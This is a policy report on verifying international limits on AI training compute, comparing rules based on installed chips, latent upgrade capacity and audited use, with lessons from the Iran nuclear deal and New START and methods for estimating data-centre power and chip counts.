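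The negotiators designed the deal around the one-year target and worked back from it to limits that inspectors could check. The deal cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, all of the oldest type, the IR-1. It also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the centrifuges use. Under these limits, Iran would enrich uranium more slowly and start with less of the work already done.

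Iran was allowed to keep the surplus centrifuges. It moved them, with the connecting pipework, to a hall at its Natanz enrichment site that the IAEA monitored continuously. They included about 1,000 of the newer IR-2m type, each capable of roughly five times as much enrichment work as an IR-1. Reinstalling the stored machines could therefore roughly double Iran's enrichment rate, so estimates of its breakout time depended heavily on how fast technicians could reinstall them.

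A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that the 5,060 IR-1s alone need twelve months, and that the stored IR-2ms would match their output once they were running. If the stored machines start after *m* months, the two groups together finish after 6 + *m*/2 months:

| Months until the stored machines run | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months |
| 6 | 9 months |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 12 or more | 12 months |

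American officials judged that reinstallation would be too slow to bring the breakout time below a year. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that quickly reinstalling the IR-2ms could cut it to about seven months. Both sides knew how many machines there were and roughly how fast they ran. They disagreed about how long it would take to fit pipes, restore vacuum and get delicate machines to run together, and nobody had timed a rushed reinstallation.

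Later events did not settle the argument. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. Iran ran IR-2m machines in the main hall at Natanz from late 2020, but it added them in stages rather than rushing to make a bomb, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast it could have added them. Iran also built up a stock of more highly enriched uranium. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could make the material for one bomb in about twelve days.

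The stock of enriched uranium had become as important as the machines that produced it, because enriching uranium further takes less work than starting from natural uranium. Similarly, a partly trained model needs less compute to finish than a new one. A developer who has legally used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model needs only 10²⁴ more to reach a limit of 10²⁵, so a breakout estimate based on chips alone can be ten times too long. The MIRI draft agreement addresses this by setting a lower compute limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones.

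### Spare room on nuclear missiles

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011 and ran until February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Many missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold. Analysts use the term *upload capacity* for the number of warheads a country could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

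An American Minuteman III missile can carry up to three warheads, but in the later years of New START the United States deployed about 400 of them with one each. Fully loading these missiles would have added 800 warheads, more than half the treaty's warhead limit, without building a new missile. American submarine-launched missiles also had spare room. In 2023, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the deployed arsenals of both the United States and Russia could double if the limits ended.

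An earlier treaty, START I of 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile to account for the room to add more. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads even if it carried one. A country could lower the assigned number only within limits, and for a large reduction it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a smaller one. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons the bomber could carry. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, and on some visits they chose a missile and counted the covered objects on its front end.

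Russia had complained about American upload capacity during the negotiations, but it also gained from the new method, because it was replacing old missiles with new ones that could carry several warheads. For the United States, the empty places were insurance in case one type of warhead developed a fault or relations with Russia got worse. The limit on missiles and bombers also limited this spare capacity. In July 2009 the two presidents had agreed only that the limit would be between 500 and 1,100, and they later settled on 700.

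Both sides could tolerate the remaining uncertainty because a few hundred extra warheads would have changed the military balance but not decided a war. Loading bombers might take days, but refitting hundreds of missiles would take months or longer and would be hard to hide completely. Even if one country finished first, the other could still retaliate from submarines at sea.

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. By the time the treaty expired, neither country had counted the other's warheads on site for almost six years. Both could still add warheads to their missiles, because the treaty had never required them to remove that capacity.

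### What carries over to data centres

Several of these methods would work for computing equipment with little change. The chemical convention's definition of capacity matches the theoretical rate of a cluster, and an inspector can calculate both without knowing about past use. The nuclear agency's rule that owners report modifications when they plan them would cover a decision to fill empty racks. Monitored storage, as at Natanz, could hold surplus chips that an owner doesn't want to destroy. Judging by New START, an agreement can leave spare room uncounted if it limits the equipment that contains that room. For a data centre, this would mean limiting the power supply and cooling.

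The Chemical Weapons Convention's conversion test would work poorly for AI data centres, because chips have so many civilian uses. A former nerve agent plant had special equipment that an ordinary factory lacked, so removing it made the plant harder to convert back. An inference cluster may have no such equipment. If a treaty required it to be no more convertible than an ordinary AI data centre, it might pass without any change. The test would need a different baseline, such as a cluster whose links are too slow for large training runs.

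An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to place compute between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian structures, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A big training cluster uses enough power and cooling to be as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter, it can serve civilian or military purposes. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how a company trains its models or which sites do military work. New START's inspectors could count warheads under covers that hid their design, but it is still uncertain whether anyone can build an equivalent for AI training that would satisfy a rival state.

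Chips and training methods also improve every year, whereas the physical properties of plutonium stay the same. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary both give 8 kilograms as the significant quantity of plutonium. A compute limit would go out of date much faster. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. A limit on the number of chips would also weaken as hardware improved, because an owner who replaced 10,000 chips with 10,000 that were twice as fast would double the cluster's rate without changing the count. Agreements on compute therefore need limits in FLOP/s rather than in chips, and a procedure for revising them without a new treaty each time.

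Chips are also easier to move than ships, plants or silos. A cluster of 10,000 H100s consists of 1,250 servers, which trucks could carry to another building. Centrifuges are the closest precedent, since they are also portable and useless until connected. The Iran deal handled them by tracking the machines as well as the hall that housed them, and a compute agreement would have to do the same with chips. The new building would still need enough power and cooling, so a record of suitable sites would help inspectors even after they lost track of a shipment.

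The reason both sides accepted New START's spare room is the hardest part to transfer to AI. The article in War on the Rocks warns that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, without the mutual vulnerability behind some nuclear treaties. If so, a state could not rely on retaliation to make up for a late warning, and it would have reason to count much more of a rival's latent capability than the United States and Russia counted of each other's. If AI leads prove short-lived, a looser rule like New START's becomes easier to defend.

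## Choosing between current equipment, latent capability and actual use

A regulator who counts only installed equipment may learn of a violation too late to stop it. Counting all the computing capacity a building could be upgraded to hold may lead to years of disputes with the owners of harmless sites. Checking what the chips are used for leaves useful work alone, but records of past use don't guarantee that the owner will use them the same way later. The right choice depends on which of these failures would most undermine the particular rule.

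### The case for latent capability

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. An owner who merely promises to use chips in a certain way still has the means to break that promise. Governments therefore have to keep monitored sites from violating the agreement, ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing undeclared chips. If they cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

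Under compute controls, a monitored site can continue permitted work as long as inspectors can check it. Where they cannot, the owner powers down the hardware and inspectors confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat closing a whole facility as a last resort, but a reliable one, because an operator can cut power to all its chips from a single point.

The principle clearly covers a change of use but is less clear about empty racks. Koopmanschap and Barten handle growth by tracking chips and do not ask how quickly an owner could fill a particular hall. The argument for counting spare room depends on how quickly owners can upgrade compared with how quickly governments can act.

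Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors visit every 90 days, and governments need 30 days to agree on a response. A site has 10,000 H100s, which would take 292 days to reach the limit at 40% utilisation. Its owner starts a prohibited run the day after a visit. If the owner adds no chips, inspectors find the run at the next visit with about 200 days left, which gives governments enough time to respond. If the owner installs 40,000 more H100s by day 60, the run reaches the limit on day 106, and the visit on day 90 leaves governments only 16 days. A count of installed equipment at the first visit would be the same in both cases.

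Critics object that almost every large building with a good power supply has some latent capability. There is some evidence for this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. They also cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with about 10,275 MW of combined capacity. At the power draw of a DGX server, that would run about 8 million H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw a lot of power around the clock.

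A building with a large power supply still needs chips, cooling and network equipment before it can train AI models. An aluminium smelter could eventually become a data centre, but it could do so in sixty days only if its owner already had that equipment. Setting a fixed number of days in the definition of latent capability therefore excludes most of these buildings, nearly all of which would otherwise count.

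If governments tracked every new chip, an owner could fill an empty hall only with chips missing from the records. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would make a cluster of 10,000 chips, which would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days if each chip ran at the speed of an H100. So until the chip records improve, spare halls deserve some attention even when their owners have bought no chips.

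Another objection is that such rules would burden owners and give power to governments. An Astral Codex Ten post, whose author contributed to Plan A, defends the plan against this objection by comparing AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and most other people notice little. The post guesses that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. It also guesses that chip making would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by strictness of regulation. Those percentiles are a rough blend of estimates from the author, a chip expert and an AI model.

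The comparison is reassuring for a rule about chips, because chips come from a few factories and go to a few thousand buildings. It would not apply to a rule that required paper mills to register because of their substations. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, and concede that these may cause a regime to fail before any technical limit does.

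### The case for installed equipment

A major advantage of basing rules on installed equipment is that inspectors can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects this to allow clear benchmarks. Two inspectors in the same hall on the same day should get the same count, and an owner can work out in advance whether the site complies.

Estimates of possible upgrades are much easier to dispute, as they were for Iran's stored centrifuges. A rule that counted spare space would also treat a company that built space early for future customers the same as one preparing a violation.

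Some proposals for international agreements cap the computing rate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, prohibits rates above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 10,100 H100s, and requires a licence above 10¹⁷. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher. Both plans also forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

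A cap on computing rate slows every run that an owner could attempt with permitted equipment, whatever the owner intends or says about the work. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the cap in *A Narrow Path* would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Aguirre's cap would need about nine and a half months.

These times hold only if the equipment stays the same. Suppose the owner of a cluster at the lower cap starts a prohibited run and, within six months, adds nine times as many chips as the cluster already had. The run would then take about fifteen months instead of eight years. Defenders of a cap can reply that the owner breaks the rule by switching on the first extra rack, so inspectors could find a violation long before the training ends. This is a good answer if inspectors visit often and know about the building, but not if the new chips are somewhere else.

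Fifteen months may also be long enough for governments to respond. The potential to upgrade matters most when the installed chips would take a long time to perform the forbidden amount of computation, but an upgrade would let the data centre finish before governments could act.

The stronger complaint about equipment caps is that they also restrict harmless work. A hospital's diagnostic software and a dangerous training run may need the same chips. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made a similar criticism of proposed bans on data centres, arguing that a ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

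### The case for actual use

The most detailed proposal for checking actual use comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for a "verified compute allocation disclosure", in which AI companies account for all the compute they use.

A company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and whether the output fed into training. It would convert usage on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. They would mainly separate work that makes models more capable, which Dean and Larsen call capabilities research and development (R&D), from everything else. Any job that contributes to capabilities would count as capabilities R&D, even if it also helps safety. The company would publish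 the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with one company's compute before and after a slowdown. The shares are examples, not measurements:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
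| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company has the same chips in both columns, so a count of its equipment would show no change. For supporters of use-based rules, the main advantage is that a government can slow the work it considers dangerous while the company keeps earning money from its existing models.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that American companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Under IFP's proposal, the government would wait until automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, then encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest work to customer services, new applications and safety.

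Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a rule only delays large training runs, researchers can use the wait to find better training methods. When a large run gets approval, it benefits from all of them at once, and capabilities may jump. Lifland calls this stored-up progress a *software overhang*. Unlike a limit on single training runs, a cap on research compute would also slow the search for better methods.

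How well such a system would work depends on the audits. Dean and Larsen regard their basic method as too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure is an estimate, not a result from a system in operation. Their main concerns include companies doing work on outside companies' computers and putting capabilities research under a harmless label, both of which could happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

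An error of 6% would be acceptable for some purposes and not for others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a blog post that introduces the proposal, considers a 15% cap on capabilities R&D. If the error is six percentage points of a company's total compute, a reported 15% could be 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but still far below the 64% in the example. If a company with 100,000 H100s were under a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, however, 6% of its chips would be 6,000 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run in 49 days.

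Even a perfect audit describes only the period it covers. Suppose the same company honestly reports that 51% of its chips served customers over the past two weeks. If it could switch those 51,000 chips to training immediately, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under six days, more than a week before the next report. That report would record the violation accurately, but only after it had happened. The "idle" category has the same limitation, because it includes spare machines and new racks that have not started work, but not chips that the company could install next month.

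Supporters answer that companies will obey if the penalties for misreporting are severe enough. Dean and Larsen would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or regulation with real penalties. They expect executives who had to sign such a document to check their staff's figures more carefully. This approach could deter a listed company with shareholders and assets to lose, but it would do much less to deter a government that had already decided to break an agreement.

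The August proposal acknowledges that a regulator would also struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects contain some of both. It would make companies publish the code and results of work in the safety share, so that a company that did capabilities research there would pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. Companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the research less useful, so the proposal suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

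Lifland concedes that checking actual use depends on knowing what equipment a company has. Auditors need to confirm both that the compute they can see does what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. A perfect log of 100,000 chips is little use if the company has 20,000 more in a building the auditors have never visited, so they still need an inventory.

### Excluding incapable sites, then checking the rest

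If an agreement needs both an inventory and checks on use, inspectors have to decide where to spend their time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that inspectors first locate the AI chips, then exclude the facilities that could not support a large training run, and finally verify that the rest are not carrying one out.

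The rules could exclude sites by the type or number of chips they have. The remaining sites would keep a register of what their chips do, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner would not need to explain every job, only to show that the unexplained chip-hours could not add up to a violation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours in thirty days, too few to complete such a run on its own even if all of them went unexplained.

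Two sites of that size could together finish the run in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart use the same figure of 5,000 chips when they warn that training across several places could undermine exclusion. Under a ban, anyone who still wanted to train would have a reason to spread the work out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

Upgrades create a similar problem. Consider a site with 2,000 H100s, an agreement that forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspections every 90 days. The installed chips can do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP between visits, which is below the limit. But if the site has power and cooling for 12,000 chips, and the owner could obtain and install the other 10,000 in 60 days, a run that started on the 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 74 days, before the inspectors came back. Three sites with 2,000 chips each could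 together reach it in 49 days without any upgrade.

"Incapable" therefore needs a stricter meaning than "too small today". A site is incapable if its owner could not complete a prohibited run before the next inspection and the response to it, even with the help of other sites and the fastest upgrade that the available chips, power, cooling and links allow. Assessors have to estimate latent capability to apply this test, even though its purpose is to leave sites alone. The combined approach still faces the dispute over upgrades, but only for small and medium-sized sites, since inspectors will watch the largest ones anyway.

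An exclusion also has to lapse when its conditions change. In the example, the site could stay excluded if its owner gave up the spare power connection, or if reliable chip records showed that the owner could not get 10,000 more chips. Slow links could also help justify the exclusion. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside links would carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This limit would do little to justify an exclusion if the owner could remove it in a weekend.

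Agreements can also exempt only groups of chips that are too small for upgrades to matter much. A group of sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft agreement leaves unmonitored, would need about five years to reach the agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Setting the threshold this low means inspecting a very long list of sites, and some risk remains because sixty such groups working together could reach the limit in only a month.

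### If compute is a poor measure of danger

All these approaches assume that a large amount of compute indicates a dangerous system. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that regulators are using the wrong measure. It compares a heavy pickup truck that a careful driver takes down a city street at 10 miles an hour with small Fiats that teenagers drive at 90, which are more dangerous despite being less powerful. In the same way, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large general one. The paper proposes regulating AI according to its intended use and examining whether its training data suits that use.

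Better algorithms make the problem worse over time, and lowering the threshold to keep up with them brings in many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, and only 335 to 1,325 known data centres exceed that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the number is between 1,325 and 30,000. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold in a little over three years to keep up.

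Heavy use of inference also weakens the link, because a developer can improve a model after its main training run, or run many copies of it to do research, and a threshold based on that training run misses both. Scher and Thiergart use the size of the main run as a stand-in for risk, but expect that future agreements may have to cover inference and later training. A limit on the computing rate works better here because it applies to the chips whatever they are doing. Use-based disclosure works better still if it records internal inference for research separately from service to customers.

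Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, as Pistillo and colleagues treat it. On this view, regulators can deal with a badly used small model under other laws, such as those on medical devices or credit, and the threshold exists to find the few developers who may produce something new.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* partly supports the reply. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). Large investors in compute may therefore stay ahead and discover new capabilities first. A filter for the largest users would still identify these investors and give governments some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up, but it would miss the smaller developers once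 they did.

A compute threshold works as a filter only if someone looks more closely at the cases it catches, and if missing some others is tolerable. Both conditions can hold for a reporting rule. A ban has no second stage, because the threshold alone decides whether training is legal. If better methods make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁵ used to be, a ban set at the higher figure permits training as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent.

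Regulators could correct for this by also measuring the models. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would have the government test companies' models, including internal ones, and adjust the required shares of compute according to the results. *AI #197* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested another measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Such tests can show that a compute threshold is out of date, but they need a finished or partly trained model. They can therefore help regulators revise a compute rule but can't replace it, because they can't assess an empty hall.

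### Which basis suits which rule

The best basis for a rule depends on how much harm a missed violation would do and whether anyone could put it right afterwards.

| Purpose of the rule | What to count first | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Installed equipment | Plans to expand |
| Export licensing | Equipment at the destination once the shipment arrives | Who will have access to it |
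| Mutual slowdown | Actual use | A verified inventory, and how fast chips could switch to training |
| Ban on large training runs | Latent capability, including linked sites | Checks on use at every site not excluded |

In domestic reporting, a mistake does little harm. If a cluster falls just below the reporting threshold, the government loses some information but can ask for it later. Installed chips are easy to count, the count is hard to dispute, and asking about planned expansion adds little work. IFP recommends that early policies impose little burden or bring benefits even if the risks prove small. A simple reporting rule meets that standard better than a register of everything that buildings could be upgraded to do.

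An export official has to decide before the chips arrive, so there is no use to audit yet. The official should give limited weight to the buyer's stated purpose, since a chip sold for inference may be able to train models later. But the official can ask how large the destination's cluster will be and who will control it. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), the United States adopted a rule of this kind on 16 November 2026, requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A cluster that size would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

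The November rule is rightly based on access rather than ownership. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of what its companies can use to train the most advanced models. An inventory of Chinese-owned buildings would miss all of this rented compute. Owners gain nothing by refusing to answer questions about a data centre's customers, because not answering raises suspicion of a violation. But ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

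In a mutual slowdown, each side wants the other to do less of one kind of work while both keep most of the benefits of AI. Only a rule about use can limit that work and leave the rest alone, and an error of a few percentage points would weaken the slowdown without ending it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by one year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent the dangers they fear, and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement. Rival governments would also need an inventory they trusted and an estimate of how quickly the other side could switch its customer-service chips back to research.

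A ban leaves the least room for error, because a single completed run could defeat its purpose. Governments drafting one therefore have good reason to count what sites could be upgraded to do in the time it takes to respond, and to exclude only those that would still be too slow. The number of sites left to inspect depends on the limit. A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP could exempt an isolated site with 10,000 H100s and no room to expand, since the run would take eight years. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site would need inspection because it could reach the limit in three days.

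## Taking stock of a facility and its room to grow

Whichever basis a rule uses, an assessor starts with a list of what the facility contains. Almost every item sets a maximum number of chips that could run there, and the lowest maximum is the number the site can run today. A hall with power for 50,000 chips but cooling for only 20,000 can run 20,000. The higher maximums show how far the site could grow once the owner removed the tightest limit, but not how long that would take.

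### Chips installed, stored and on order

An inspector can count installed chips by opening the racks and reading serial numbers. Counts in news reports are less reliable because product names are ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, and its GB200 NVL72 server holds 72 B200s. A report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centres. A reader who took it to mean 50,000 GB200s would count 100,000 B200s, and one who took it to mean 50,000 servers would count 3.6 million.

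Some chips in a data centre are idle on any given day. They may be waiting for a job, or the owner may keep them as spares to replace chips that fail, and an inspector can't tell which by looking. The owner of a site near a compute limit has a reason to call them spares. It is safer to count every working chip with power and a network connection as installed, because someone can assign it a job at any time.

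Stored and ordered chips limit how far the site can grow without another purchase. They can be tallied from warehouse counts, contracts and sellers' delivery records. A company with several sites may not have decided where an order will go, so the same chips could appear in two inventories or in none. Ordered chips may also be faster than those already installed. By January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An inventory should therefore record orders in FLOP/s as well as in number of chips.

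### Power and backup generation

A facility's power can mean at least three things. *Connected power* is what the substation and cables can deliver now, *contracted power* is what the utility has agreed to supply, perhaps after it builds a new line, and *load* is what the meter shows. These can differ widely at one site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW of IT power (power for computing hardware alone), with 1,925 MW planned by 2028. An assessor who used the planned figure would credit the site with almost twice its present capacity.

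Plans also change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. The inventory should therefore list contracted power separately, with the date when the utility expects to deliver it.

Metered consumption, by contrast, understates a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that averages 100 MW may therefore have equipment that could draw between 125 and 167 MW.

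An assessor can estimate how many chips a facility could support from its power capacity. A DGX H100 server draws up to 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the figure to 1.45 kilowatts. It then multiplies by the *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so each H100 needs 1.74 or 2.03 kilowatts in all. At those rates, 100 MW supports 57,000 or 49,000 H100s, compared with 78,000 if the assessor counts only the servers.

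The ratings of backup generators appear on the machines and in air quality permits. Owners often install enough generators to carry the site's peak load, so their total rating is a useful clue to the site's size. But Epoch AI finds that some sites have much less backup, and that this is increasingly common among the largest. Generators can also supplement the site's grid supply. Permits usually limit the hours a diesel generator may run, but an owner breaking an agreement on AI might ignore an air quality permit too. Gas turbines built as a main power source count as supply, not backup.

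### More computing from the same power

Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so an owner can install them to raise a site's computing rate without a larger power connection. The table compares figures for H100 servers, worked out as above, with figures for three sites from Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column uses the 16-bit rate.

| Equipment | Chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Trillion FLOP/s per watt |
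|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 476 | 0.47 |
| DGX H100 servers | H100 | 688 | 0.68 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | Several TPU generations | 840 | 0.83 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, November 2026 | Nvidia GPUs | 1,184 | 1.17 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | Several TPU generations | 2,289 | 2.27 |

A hall with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 69,000 H100s. With the same computing per megawatt as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, it would hold the equivalent of 118,000. Google's Omaha site would increase its power by two thirds between 2026 and 2028, but its computing rate would increase four and a half times.

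These ratios are estimates because Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site holds. It infers them from the owner's recent purchases, then calculates the computing rate from the power. An error about the chips would change the ratio by the same factor. Epoch AI also defines its H100-equivalent by the 8-bit rate. This gives the same number as the 16-bit rate for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits, but a chip with no 8-bit mode would count for about half as much as it would under the 16-bit rate.

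The listings in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* show the record for computing capacity at one site doubling every seven months and the record for power doubling every ten. Together these imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year. An inventory that gives a site's spare power in megawatts therefore needs to state a chip model so that the power can be converted into FLOP/s, and the converted figure will be out of date within a year or two.

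### Cooling, space, network and staff

Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so cooling limits a site as firmly as power does. Engineers measure cooling capacity in megawatts of heat removed. Many of the newest servers need liquid piped to the chips, and a hall built for air cooling can't take them without new plumbing. Cooling equipment also removes less heat on a hot day, so its nameplate rating can overstate its capacity. According to Epoch AI, a unit's actual capacity can range from half to twice what its size suggests, depending on how the operator runs it.

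The assessor should count only rack positions that have enough power and cooling, because it is easy to overestimate free rack space by looking at empty floor. A rack of four DGX H100 servers draws about 41 kilowatts, several times what older halls supply to each rack, so the owner may have to leave gaps between full racks. The weight the floor can bear, in kilograms per square metre, is a separate limit. Some of the newest liquid-cooled racks weigh well over a tonne, and an upper floor designed for office servers may need strengthening before it can hold them.

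Network switches and cables limit how many chips can work on one job. The number of free ports determines how many chips could be added today, but buying more of the same switches may not be enough for growth beyond that. In a common design, called a fat tree, each switch in the lower layers uses half its ports for the layer below and half for the layer above. With 64-port switches, three layers can connect at most 2 × 32³ = 65,536 chips at full speed. A larger cluster needs a fourth layer, bigger switches or slower links between groups of chips. Epoch AI's totals don't show how many chips are linked, because it counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre whether or not a network joins them.

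The number of staff mainly limits how fast a site can be upgraded. A payroll shows how many technicians normally work there, but contractors do much of the installation at large data centres and may appear only in invoices. The engineers who run a training job can also work from another city. So a short staff list is weak evidence that a site couldn't expand.

### Estimating a site from outside

A government without inspection rights has to estimate these items from a distance. The most detailed public method is Epoch AI's. Its researchers first look for sites in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and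 a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

The researchers then estimate IT power from the cooling equipment. They count the units and fans, measure the fans, and apply a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The formula gives 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

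Mistaking the type of cooling equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. When the researchers applied the cooling tower formula to Fairwater in Wisconsin, they got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

If the researchers know the number and type of chips, they can calculate IT power from those instead, a method Epoch AI considers more reliable. Companies sometimes disclose this information. The developer Crusoe, for example, published the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI had six estimates for that site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

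Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. When Epoch AI compared the cooling formula with other evidence, the results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but it had adjusted the formula using some of the same data, so errors could be larger at new sites. The work is also hard to repeat exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

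The number of chips is less certain than the power. Horinger's 170 MW would support 81,000 H100-equivalents with the Huawei chips that Epoch AI believes are there, but 201,000 at Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power. The method also assumes that the owner has installed as many chips as the cooling equipment supports. If half the racks are empty, an outsider will count chips that aren't there. This error matters less for a rule about latent capability, because the cooling equipment shows what the site could soon run.

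Electricity records can help confirm an estimate, because data centres draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten note that getting these records requires the utility's cooperation, and that an owner can avoid creating them by generating power on site.

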